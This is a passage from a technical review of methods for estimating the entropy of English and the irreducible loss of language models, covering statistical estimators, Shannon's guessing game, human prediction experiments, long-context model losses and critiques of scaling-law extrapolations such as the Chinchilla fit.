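| SENECA | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Corrections help most when the sample misses many symbols, but even the smallest error in those columns is about half a nat. That is far too large to tell whether a language model is within a few hundredths of a nat of the irreducible loss. The ranking of the methods also changes with the source, and Bastos and Montalvão found that their own method, Chao–Shen and a method based on linear programming performed about equally well.

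### How many draws are enough?

No correction can remove the bias for every source. The expected value of any estimate from N draws is a polynomial in the symbol probabilities, of degree at most N. For a coin, it is the average of the estimates for each possible number of heads, weighted by the probability of that number, which is a polynomial in the coin's bias. Entropy contains a logarithm, so no polynomial equals it for every source. Wu and Yang (2014) give this argument in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* and credit it to Paninski.

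A polynomial can still come close. Wu and Yang approximate p ln 1/p with one for symbols that appear rarely, and use a corrected plug-in estimate for the rest. They prove that for the worst source with K symbols, the best possible mean squared error is, up to constant factors,

(K / (N ln K))² + (ln K)² / N

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For the plug-in estimate, the first term is (K/N)², so it needs on the order of K draws, while the best methods need on the order of K/ln K. With fewer than that, no method is reliable for every source. For a million symbols, K/ln K is about 72,000, but this is only a guide because the constants are unknown. Valiant and Valiant had already established the K/ln K threshold, and Jiao and colleagues independently found a similar polynomial method that achieves the same error rate.

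In simulations with 100,000 symbols and only 1,000 to 5,000 draws, Wu and Yang's estimator and other modern estimators were clearly more accurate than Miller–Madow. But reducing the required sample size by a factor of ln K, where K is the number of possible symbols, makes little difference for phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, and dividing by ln K only reduces that to about 6 × 10²¹.

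Some sources have no fixed K because new symbols keep turning up. Mesner shows that accuracy then depends on how fast the probabilities fall. If the probability of the j-th most common symbol falls at least as fast as 1/j², the error can shrink like 1/√N, as it does for an ordinary average. Word frequencies fall more slowly, roughly like 1/j (*Zipf's law*). If they fell like 1/j^1.1, Mesner's bound on the bias would shrink like N^−0.09, and halving that bound would take about 2,000 times as much text.

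### Blocks of text

The methods so far assume that draws are independent, but successive characters in a text depend on each other. One solution is to count blocks of m consecutive characters. If H(m) is the entropy of a block, then H(m) − H(m − 1) is the entropy of a character given the m − 1 before it. For a source whose statistics don't change over time, this difference falls towards the entropy rate as m grows.

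The number of possible blocks grows exponentially with block length. With 27 symbols, there are about 20,000 possible blocks of three symbols and 2 × 10¹⁴ blocks of ten. Most of those would never occur in a real language, but the number of typical blocks also grows exponentially for any source with a positive entropy rate. At one bit per character, there are at least about a trillion typical blocks of forty characters.

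In short texts, the plug-in bias makes the results meaningless even for small blocks. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) counts the blocks in "banana". It has five blocks of two letters, "ba", "an", "na", "an" and "na", of which three are distinct. The plug-in entropy is 1.46 bits for single letters, 1.52 for blocks of two and 1.50 for blocks of three. The estimated entropy of a letter given the previous two is therefore 1.50 − 1.52 = −0.02 bits, which is impossible because conditional entropy can't be negative.

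The same thing can happen with millions of words. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) calculated entropies for blocks of up to six symbols, fitted an exponential curve and took its limit as the entropy rate. With an alphabet of about 45 characters there are already four million possible blocks of four, and Scharringhausen acknowledges that the samples are too small. At the setting that makes models choose words most randomly, the estimated entropy rate was below zero, which is impossible, for both families of models, including one that had produced over ten million words. Since the method can be that wrong, the smaller differences it found are not good evidence that language models write less varied text than people, as the results appeared to show.

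### How far back does a passage match?

In 1998, Kontoyiannis and colleagues published an estimator that does not require a block length. It builds on Lempel–Ziv compression, which replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. The estimator measures how long a passage must be before it has no earlier copy.

The reasoning is short. If the entropy rate is h bits per character, a typical passage of length L has a probability of about 2^(−hL). A stretch of n earlier characters probably contains a copy if n is larger than 2^(hL), so matches run to a length of about (log₂ n)/h. Turning this round gives

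h ≈ log₂ n ÷ average length of the shortest new passage

Take the string "the cat and the car", count spaces as characters and let n be 12.

1. Start at the second "the" and look back at the previous 12 characters, "the cat and ". The passage "the ca" occurs there but "the car" does not, so the shortest new passage has length 7.
2. Move one character to the right and move the 12-character window along too. Now "he ca" occurs in the window but "he car" does not, so the length is 6.
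3. Continue to the end. The remaining lengths are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.
4. The average of the seven lengths is 4, and log₂ 12 is 3.58, so the estimate is 0.90 bits per character.

If the last word were "dog", the lengths would be 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the estimate would be 1.39 bits. Longer texts make the estimate less sensitive to single words, but the bias falls slowly. For simple sources with short memory, the average length is (log₂ n)/h plus a constant, which the formula ignores. If h is 1 bit and the constant is 1, the estimate is about 5% too low with a window of a million characters. Halving the error takes a window of a trillion characters, because squaring n only doubles its logarithm.

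Real text also repeats itself more than simple sources do. Tanaka-Ishii found repeated passages of nearly 60 characters in *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of 587,000 characters. When she shuffled the characters, longer passages were repeated far less often than shorter ones. Stock phrases and quotations can therefore have a large effect on a match-length estimate.

### Why long memory slows everything down

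In 1990, Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's experiments on English and conjectured that the entropy per character approaches its limit as a power law. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, states a version in which the entropy of a block of length t is

H(t) ≈ h·t + A·t^β, with β between 0 and 1

Dividing by t gives the entropy per symbol, which is A·t^(β−1) above the entropy rate h. Hilberg roughly estimated β as 0.5 from data on at most 100 characters. At that value, blocks must be four times as long to halve the gap. Later work with compression programs gave about 0.8, so blocks must be 32 times as long to halve it.

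The *Santa Fe process* is a simple source that behaves this way. It starts with an endless list of coin flips, which Dębowski calls the knowledge. At each step, it draws a number k with probability proportional to, for example, 1/k^1.25, and outputs k together with the k-th coin flip. The flips never change, so the first mention of each k reveals one unpredictable bit, and every later mention repeats it. With an unlimited past, every k has almost certainly come up before, so the entropy rate is the entropy of drawing k. But in a finite stretch of t steps, new numbers keep turning up, and their count grows like t^0.8.

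With these probabilities, a predictor that can use only the last 1,000 symbols encounters a k that doesn't appear in them about 27% of the time. Its best possible loss is therefore 0.27 bits per symbol above the entropy rate. With a million symbols, the gap is still 0.07 bits. Analyzing short blocks would not show that this part of the loss is avoidable, because the flips look perfectly random until a number comes up again. The process consists only of facts that recur after long intervals, with no grammar or other complicated structure.

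### Extrapolating from compression

The size of a compressed file gives another estimate of entropy. On average, it can't be too low, because the expected size of the compressed text can't be less than the text's entropy. Compression programs learn from the text as they process it, so their bits per character fall as the text gets longer. To estimate the entropy rate, researchers fit a curve to these figures and extend it to infinite length.

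Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski extrapolated the entropy rate in 2016 from texts of up to 7.8 gigabytes in six languages. They used *prediction by partial matching*, a method that predicts each character from what followed the same context earlier. They preferred a curve that applies a power law to the logarithm of the compression rate, because it fitted better than Hilberg's power law. They concluded that the entropy rate is positive and about 20% below the rate measured without extrapolation. According to Dębowski, the exponent β was close to 0.8 in every language.

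The choice between those two curves can change the estimate by more than 20%. Suppose a program compresses a text to 2.40 bits per character at a million characters, 2.00 at ten million and 1.70 at a hundred million. Both curves fit all three points exactly, but Hilberg's power law levels off at 0.80 bits and the other curve at 0.45. Compressing a billion characters would hardly help to choose between them, because their predictions at that length are 1.475 and 1.471 bits. A language model's loss of 0.85 bits would be almost optimal if the power law were right, but nearly twice the minimum if the other curve were.

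The curve's limit is the compression program's limit, which may be higher than the entropy rate if the program can't learn some of the structure in the text. An extrapolated figure is therefore not a lower bound on the entropy rate. It is also no longer a reliable upper bound, because the extrapolated curve may go too low.

Tanaka-Ishii's recent fits show how hard it is to tell from a single book whether the entropy rate is zero. She used variants of block entropy that give more weight to common blocks, and left out the h·t term because the available block lengths were too short to separate it from the slower-growing part. For *The Hermit of Far End*, a curve based on a power of log t explained more than 97% of the variation, compared with 90% to 96% for a power law. If either curve continued forever, the entropy rate would be zero, but a curve with a positive rate could look much the same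 over these lengths.

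## How predictable is English?

People who read English well can often guess the next letter of a text. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used this ability to estimate the entropy of English, and researchers have repeated and varied the experiment since.

### The guessing game

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a player guesses an unfamiliar text one character at a time, guessing each character until they get it right. There are 27 possible characters, the letters and the space. The result is the number of guesses each character took. In one game of 102 characters, the player was right on the first guess 79 times and on the second 8 times. Only 8 characters took more than five guesses.

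This list of numbers contains the same information as the text. Shannon imagines that the player has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could recover the text by making the listed number of guesses for each character and keeping the last one. So, given the earlier text, the uncertainty about the next character equals the uncertainty about the next number.

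Write qᵢ for the fraction of characters that take i guesses. If we ignore the earlier text, the entropy of the numbers is Σ qᵢ log₂ 1/qᵢ. Knowing the earlier text can only lower the average uncertainty, so

conditional entropy ≤ Σ qᵢ log₂ 1/qᵢ

This upper bound holds for any player, good or bad, apart from sampling error. For the motorcycle text it is 1.42 bits per character.

The lower bound requires an ideal player, who always guesses the most probable character first, then the second most probable, and so on.

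1. Take one context and sort the true probabilities of the next character from largest to smallest, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
2. Cut this distribution into horizontal layers. Layer i covers the i most probable characters equally and has a total probability of i(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁).
3. An equal spread over i characters has an entropy of log₂ i. A mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, so the entropy in this context is at least Σ i(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.
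4. Average over contexts. For an ideal player, the average of pᵢ is qᵢ, which gives

conditional entropy ≥ Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

For the motorcycle text this comes to 0.72 bits. The two bounds differ because the guess counts don't show how confident the player was. Suppose an ideal player needs one guess for 75% of characters and two for the rest. If every character is a 75–25 choice, the entropy is 0.81 bits, the upper bound. If half the characters are certain and the other half are even choices between two, the entropy is 0.5 bits, the lower bound. A longer game would not tell these sources apart. English is somewhere in between because, as Mahoney points out, letters at the start of a word are harder to guess than others.

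For the main experiment, Shannon used passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With about 100 letters of context, the player's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Each figure is based on only 100 guessed characters, so sampling error is noticeable. The upper bound rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the known context grew from five letters to six, although more context can't increase the true entropy.

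### What if the player is not ideal?

Suppose the context fully determines each character, but the player can only narrow it down to two and then picks one at random. Half the characters take one guess and half take two. The formulas for the upper and lower bounds both give exactly 1 bit, but the true entropy is zero, so the lower bound is wrong even though the upper bound still holds.

Shannon noted that the proof covers only an ideal predictor. He was still fairly confident in the lower bound, because his rough calculations suggested that it was loose enough to make up for human mistakes. But a calculation based on human guesses can't account for patterns that no human has noticed. McAllester and Stratos proved that samples of text can't provide a useful distribution-free lower bound, and Shannon's method avoids this limit only by assuming that the player ranks the characters perfectly.

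### Betting instead of guessing

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, asked players to bet on the next character. The player divides all their money among the 27 characters, and the bank pays 27 times the stake on the one that comes up. If the player put a fraction b of the money on that character, their capital is multiplied by 27b. A player who starts with 1 unit and has S units after n characters therefore satisfies

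log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S = average of log₂ 1/b

The right-hand side is the log loss of the bets. A player with a loss of 1.3 bits per character multiplies their money by about 11 at every step.

Having the player bet on each letter gives a single estimate of entropy instead of Shannon's two bounds, because the bets show how confident the player is in each prediction. If the statistics of the source are stable and the player bets in proportion to the true probabilities, the estimate converges to the entropy rate. For any other player, it is an upper bound in the long run.

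Twelve people bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, and their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two people who bet on 220 characters of a psychology book had losses of 1.26 and 1.30. According to Dębowski's *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (2018), the often-quoted figure of 1.25 bits comes from a committee that combined the players' bets.

Seventy-five characters is only about fourteen words. If the loss on single characters has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over 75 of them has a standard error of about 0.23 bits, so the difference between 1.25 and Shannon's 1.3 is well within sampling error. Mahoney adds that betting is tedious and that people tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which raises their loss.

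### The game online

In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii first tried the betting version online, but most players gave up. They returned to Shannon's game and recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The players made 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their first guess was right less than 20% of the time at the start of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time after about 100 characters.

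With everyone's guesses included, the lowest upper bound was 1.41 bits per character, at the 70th character. Extending a power-law curve to unlimited context lowered it only to 1.39. But Ren and colleagues don't rule out an entropy rate of zero, because a curve that falls to zero would also fit reasonably well over such a short range.

The large sample also let Ren and colleagues check how much small samples had affected the earlier experiments. When they drew random sets of 1,000 sessions (one person working on one sentence), the extrapolated bound averaged 1.41 bits. With sets of 100, it averaged 1.34, and 90% of the results were between 1.12 and 1.47. Small samples miss rare outcomes, which lowers the average, as it does for plug-in estimates. Shannon had 100 observations at each context length, so his figure of 1.3 bits was probably too low for the player who produced it. That player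 was Shannon's wife, according to a source that Ren and colleagues cite.

Their final figure is lower, 1.22 bits, because it uses only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. They argue that careless players should not count because entropy concerns the best possible prediction. That is reasonable, but choosing sessions by their scores also selects easy sentences and lucky guesses, so the figure is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Choosing players by their scores on one set of sentences and testing them on another would have kept the guarantee. Some players may also have looked the sentences up, which the experiment could not prevent.

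### A repeat in Ukrainian

*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) shows the effect of this selection more clearly. Lavreniuk and colleagues recruited 184 volunteers, showed them the first 70 characters of a sentence from a news article and had them guess what followed. Ukrainian has 33 letters, so there were 34 options including the space. They removed 30 sessions with suspicious scores and then the weakest 65% of the rest, which gave an upper estimate of 1.201 bits per character. They also published results for other cut-offs.

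| Weakest sessions dropped | Upper figure (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.830 |
| 50% | 1.382 |
| 65% | 1.201 |
| 80% | 0.896 |
| 90% | 0.327 |

The figure never levels off, so nothing in the data justifies stopping at 65%. Lavreniuk and colleagues chose that cut-off because unpaid volunteers make less effort than paid workers, and because it gave one of the narrowest confidence intervals. That interval, from 1.10 to 1.19 bits, excludes the estimate of 1.201. They attribute the mismatch to small samples (about 120 observations remained at each position in the sentence). But sampling error of this size is small compared with the effect of the cut-off.

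Lavreniuk and colleagues also report a lower bound of 0.599 bits. They cite Shannon for it, but their formula, Σ qᵢ log₂ i, is weaker than the one Shannon proved. It is still valid for an ideal player, because the i-th most probable character can't have a probability above 1/i. Rearranging Shannon's sum shows that it adds (i − 1) log₂ (i/(i − 1)) bits for each character that takes i guesses, which is between 1 and 1.44 bits for every character not guessed on the first try. For the motorcycle text, the weaker formula gives 0.46 bits and Shannon's gives 0.72.

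For the Ukrainian data, the difference would be smallest if every character missed on the first guess had taken all 34 guesses. Even then, Shannon's formula would give 0.77 bits.

That is higher than the loss of an existing predictor, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Lavreniuk and colleagues tested language models on the same sentences, and the best, Google's Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.717 bits per character. The comparison is rough because the models read the original text, including lowercase letters and punctuation, while the volunteers saw only capital letters and spaces. Still, the most likely explanation is that the volunteers did not rank the characters as an ideal player would.

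Lavreniuk and colleagues instead think the models have overfitted to news, because several come close to the human lower bound. This argument seems weak. The articles appeared after the models' training data ended, and knowing how journalists write is a fair advantage in predicting journalism. The human figure is also a lower bound on the entropy only if people guess ideally, which is in doubt.

The smallest Gemma-3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.980 bits. Ignoring sampling error, at least 0.26 bits of that was excess.

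### Longer contexts

Language models can also use far more context than human players are willing to read. Scheibner and colleagues compared four transformers with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and found that the loss of all four on web pages was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models had almost the same loss. The fourth, which the researchers had trained themselves on much less data, had a somewhat higher loss but followed a similar curve.

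About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from tokens that became almost certain as the context grew. The rest came from a gradual decrease across the other tokens. A check that used no language model also found long-range structure in web text, where characters thousands of positions apart still carry a little information about each other.

However, the falling figure is an upper bound. The models predict better when they have seen more of the page, but a better predictor might do equally well with less of it. The context in this experiment also began near the start of the document every time, so a longer context meant a later position. If the later parts of long web pages are more repetitive, that would explain some of the fall.

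The loss on poetry, by contrast, was higher and seemed to level off, although Scheibner and colleagues followed it over only half as many tokens as the web pages. They don't know whether the difference comes from the poems themselves or from how much similar text was in the models' training data.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* fits these curves with a theory that assumes a plateau. In the theory, each document has its own variant of a random grammar. A reader gradually works out which variant it is, so the loss falls roughly as a power of the context length towards a constant. For web text, the fitted constants are 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84 bits per character for the three models that agreed, and 0.71 for the fourth. With the first model, the constant is 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry.

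The curves fit well over most of the range, but they can't show that the plateau exists. For two of the models, the measured loss kept falling over the last fivefold increase in context while the fitted curve was flattening out. Three models with almost the same loss at 10,000 characters had constants as much as 0.12 bits apart, which is a sign of how uncertain the extrapolation is.

The lowest constant, 0.71 bits per character, is odd because it belongs to the model with the worst measured loss. The paper also gives that model's constant as 2.70 nats per token, the highest of the four. The two figures match only if the model's tokens average about 5.5 characters, but Scheibner and colleagues report four to five. With 4.8 characters per token, the constant would be 0.81 bits per character, so the published 0.71 may be a conversion error.

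### Can theory supply the number?

An estimate that doesn't come from a predictor's loss would be a valuable check. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) try to derive one from the way texts divide into parts. A story has a few main parts, each part has a few smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. Their model splits a text into at most K chunks, with every possible split equally likely, and then splits each chunk in the same way. When K is 4, ten tokens can be split in 286 ways. The entropy of the whole tree of splits grows in proportion to the length of the text, and for K = 4 it is about 2.5 nats per token.

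A language model with 70 billion parameters had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. Zhong and colleagues did not choose K = 4 to match that loss. They had proposed it in earlier work, linking it to the number of items people can hold in working memory, and it also gave the best fit when they asked language models to divide the stories into meaningful chunks. The best K was 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry. The measured loss was also lower for children's stories than for the Reddit stories, and highest for modern poetry.

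The trend across genres is interesting, but it is doubtful that the close match at K = 4 measures the floor. A tree records where the text is divided, but not which words it contains. If the text determined its tree, and real trees were as random as the model assumes, the tree alone would account for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats per token. That would leave only 0.06 nats for the choice of words, which seems far too little. More likely, real trees are less random than the model's, or the match is partly a coincidence. Either way, 2.5 nats is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of the stories.

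### What agreement between models shows

When three models from different developers have almost the same loss at long contexts, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or one tokenizer. The agreement also suggests that loss really does fall as context grows for predictors of this kind. It isn't enough to conclude that the models have all reached the irreducible loss.

However, these models have too much in common. They are all transformers trained to predict the next token, largely on text from the web, and a pattern that is hard for one of them to learn is probably hard for the others. On the output of a good pseudorandom generator, they would all have a loss of about 1 bit per symbol, even though the true entropy is close to zero. In the Ukrainian test, larger models of the same family kept doing better, up to 27 billion parameters. Similar losses among small models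 may therefore show only what models of that size can do.

Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's loss with the entropy of its own predictions, which measures how uncertain the model was on average. At long contexts, the two values were close for three of the four models. They would be equal if the predictions were the true probabilities, but Scheibner and colleagues caution that the closeness could have other explanations. The two values are also equal for a model that ignores context and gives every token its overall frequency.

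Disagreement between models is easier to interpret. With fewer than 100 characters of context, the four models had clearly different losses on the same text, so at least three of them had excess loss.

### Which English?

The entropy of English varies with the type of text, so even a perfect method would not give a single number. Shannon noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry are generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose, and that the type of text matters more as the context grows. Palada and Malone, in *Entropy Estimates for the Irish Language*, compressed three English texts with the same program and got 1.53 bits per character for the King James Bible, 1.61 for the Irish constitution and 1.20 for the European Union's data protection regulation. They also cite an estimate of about 2.2 for James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

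Predictability also depends on when a text was written, because vocabulary and spelling change and new names appear, but none of these experiments isolates this effect. The King James Bible and the data protection regulation are four centuries apart, but they also differ in genre. The character set matters too. The human games used 27 symbols without punctuation, while Scheibner and colleagues used 93, including capitals, digits and punctuation, so bits per character means something slightly different in the two kinds of experiment.

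To explain the underlying mathematical problem, Dębowski imagines picking a coin at random from several with different biases and then tossing it forever. The entropy rate of the whole process is an average over the coins, but measuring one sequence gives only the rate of the chosen coin. Texts may work like this, since a mathematics book keeps using "lemma" and a romance keeps using "love", however long they are. Dębowski adds that in practice estimates vary less between texts than this argument might suggest.

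For a model that predicts many kinds of text, the floor is the average of the floors for each kind, weighted by its share of the text. Suppose the fitted constants for Wikipedia and poetry, 0.69 and 1.20 bits per character, were the true floors. On an equal mixture, the floor would be 0.945 bits per character, and a model with a loss of 0.95 would be almost optimal. The same loss on Wikipedia alone would be 0.26 bits above the floor.

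## Can the floor be read off a scaling law?

Language models' loss falls very regularly as they get larger and train on more text. One way to estimate the floor is to extend this trend to an unlimited model with unlimited data and take the loss where it levels off. This method needs no human guessers and works for images as well as text. But the estimate depends heavily on the formula used to extend the trend, and on details of the fit that barely change how well the curve matches the data.

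### The method and its history

Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record the final loss of each and fit a formula to the results. The most popular formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit picks the five constants E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so only E remains. Researchers read E as the entropy of the data and the other two terms together as the excess loss, or KL divergence.

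Early scaling laws for language had no constant. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text. With enough data, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, so doubling the size of the model lowered it by about 5%. A law like this eventually predicts a loss close to zero, which can't be right if language has positive entropy. The measurements showed no sign of levelling off, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated the floor from a contradiction between two of their laws:

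1. With the best use of a given amount of compute C (the number of arithmetic operations in training), the loss fell like C^−0.050.
2. With a limited dataset, the loss fell like D^−0.095.
3. The most efficient training runs used an amount of data that grew only like C^0.26, so the data law allowed the loss to fall no faster than about C^−0.025.
4. At some point, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data allow. They put the crossing at about 1.7 nats per token.

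"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggests that models might have extracted all the reliable information in text by the crossing point, which would make the loss there, 1.7 nats per token, a rough estimate of the entropy. The tokens averaged 4.3 characters, so this is 0.57 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. But the paper also warns that the crossing point could move by a factor of ten in either direction. If the compute at the crossing changes that much, the loss there can be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.9 nats. With the rounded constants printed in the paper, the curves cross at about 1.5 nats.

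The estimate also depended on data growing slowly with compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that data should grow roughly like the square root of compute. With that growth and the other exponents unchanged, the two laws fall like C^−0.048 and C^−0.050. These exponents are almost equal, so a tiny error in either one greatly changes where the laws cross.

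*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) added a constant to the formula and applied it to images, video and mathematics problems. It concluded that models with about a billion parameters were nearly perfect predictors of photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

Each image consists of 192 numbers, three colour values for each of 64 pixels, and the fitted floor was 602 nats per image. According to the fitted law, a model with 10,000 parameters is about 60 nats per image above the floor, and one with a billion is about 4 above. Most of the decline therefore happened within the range of models they trained, which makes this a better case than most for estimating the floor from a scaling law.

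Still, the estimated excess of 4 nats is only 0.6% of the total loss, so a 1% error in the floor would be larger than the excess. Fitting the loss against model size gave a constant of 3.12 nats per number, and fitting it against compute gave 3.13. The difference is about 2 nats per image, half of the estimated excess.

A small excess can also matter more than it seems to. Henighan and colleagues found that when models of 32 × 32 pixel images were trained further to classify images, larger models did better, even at sizes where the loss at predicting pixels had begun to level off. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy, because even the largest models' losses still followed a power law with no constant term.

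Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues did get one, E = 1.69 nats per token, from a fit to over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described E as the "entropy of natural text", a reading that is still common. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, a 2025 paper on models that generate text by diffusion, gives the constant the same meaning, and *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) does so for images.

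### When is the constant the entropy?

Hoffmann and colleagues started from an exact decomposition. A model's expected loss is the sum of three parts:

- the loss of the Bayes predictor, which is the entropy;
- the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters;
- the extra loss of the trained model compared with that best model.

This is true by definition. The formula adds the assumptions that the second part depends only on N, that the third depends only on D, and that both shrink to zero as power laws. In simpler settings, theory suggests exponents of about 0.5, but the fitted ones were 0.34 and 0.28.

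E equals the entropy only if the power laws continue without limit, the model family can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily well, and training finds those approximations. Henighan and colleagues state that their interpretation only makes sense if a transformer with unlimited size and data would match the true distribution exactly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also assumes that training succeeds in order to derive convergence to the conditional entropy.

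A good fit does not show that any of this is true. The power laws already showed signs of trouble in the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla study after its final model. When they fitted straight lines to the lowest losses at each level of compute, on logarithmic scales, the small, medium and large runs gave different slopes.

The model family may also be unable to reach the true entropy. On the output of the pseudorandom generator from earlier sections, the fit would give E = 1 bit per symbol with a tiny error bar, although the true entropy is almost zero.

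Training can fall short too. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues overestimated the loss achievable with less data, because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training. (The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.)

Like the extrapolated compression rates, E is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy.

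The mathematics problems in the study by Henighan and colleagues show that the constant can be positive even when the answers are fully predictable. Each problem had one correct answer, and only the answer's characters counted towards the loss, so the entropy was zero. On test problems harder than the training problems, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per character in the fit against model size and 0.14 in the fit against compute. This is not a completely fair test, since models trained on easier problems may never learn to solve harder ones, but neither constant can be the entropy of the answers.

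Sparse autoencoders are a clearer counterexample. They convert another network's internal activations into a small number of active features, then reconstruct the activations from those features. Their loss is the squared error of the reconstruction rather than log loss. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the floor should be zero.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to sparse autoencoders in 2024 and found that the fit was much worse without a constant term. They suspect that activations contain some components with a clear structure and others closer to noise, and that the loss on the noisy ones falls very slowly as the autoencoder grows.

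A slow power law can easily be mistaken for a constant. Suppose one part of the loss falls like N^−0.3 and another like N^−0.04. When N grows a thousandfold, the first part shrinks by 87% and the second by only 24%. A fit with a single power law and a constant would count most of the slow part as irreducible, even though it approaches zero as N grows. The loss on text may well have slow parts like this, such as the loss from rare facts that a model learns only after a lot of training.

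### Chinchilla's excess loss

The final Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the formula, its excess loss is the sum of the last two terms. With the published constants, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the excess is 0.247 nats per token.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit. They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed 245 from a chart that showed each model's loss as a colour, readable to within about 0.01 nats. They left out five runs with unusually high losses, in which the models had seen very little data for their size, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

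They also found that the optimiser had stopped too early in the original fit, which the Chinchilla researchers confirmed, and that the published exponents were rounded. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term for Chinchilla by 15%. The table shows what each set of constants implies for that model, in nats per token. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Excess | Total loss |
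|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

Total loss differs by only 2% between the published constants and the refit, but the excess is 57% higher under the published constants. Nearly all of the difference is in the data term. Under the published constants, unlimited data would lower the loss of a model this size by 0.163 nats, more than twice the improvement under the refit.

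In the middle of the measured range, the fits are even harder to tell apart. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the unrounded constants and the refit both predict a loss of 2.53 nats, but the excess over the floor is 0.84 nats with the unrounded constants and 0.71 with the refit.

The refit is better than the original fit. It matches the reconstructed data more closely, and it implies that a model of Chinchilla's size uses compute best when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. That agrees with Chinchilla's own ratio and with the two other methods in the original study, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

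The original error bars were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that estimating the exponents that precisely would have required about 600,000 training runs. They put the standard error of their own estimate of E at 0.03, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.76 to 1.88. If the total loss of 1.974 were exactly right, the excess would be between 0.10 and 0.22 nats. This interval covers only random error and assumes the formula is correct.

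### Many fits match the data equally well

Fitting software reports one set of constants, but others may match the data just as well. A curve with a higher floor and a faster decline can look almost the same over the measured range as one with a lower floor and a slower decline.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this matters on four collections of language-model training runs, including those from the Chinchilla study and from Meta's Llama 3. Each had between 81 and 149 runs. For each collection, they did the following:

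1. They ran the standard fitting procedure and recorded the misfit, a measure of how far the formula was from the data.
2. They searched for other constants with the same misfit or a lower one.
3. Among these, they picked the fits with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data.
4. They compared how much compute the two extreme fits required for the same target loss.

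The answers differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. The search may have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges are at least this wide. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating to unlimited scale, which is much further from the data than 300 times.

Some of this disagreement comes from poor optimisation. Across the four collections, the standard procedure's misfit was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value.

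Mlodozeniec and Frei could calculate this because they developed a search that is guaranteed not to discard the best fit. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant never lowers a run's predicted loss. If each constant is restricted to an interval, the lowest and highest values of the constants then give the lowest and highest possible predictions. The program uses these predictions to calculate a lower bound on the misfit for any constants in those intervals. It discards sets of intervals that can't beat the best fit so far and splits the others into smaller ones.

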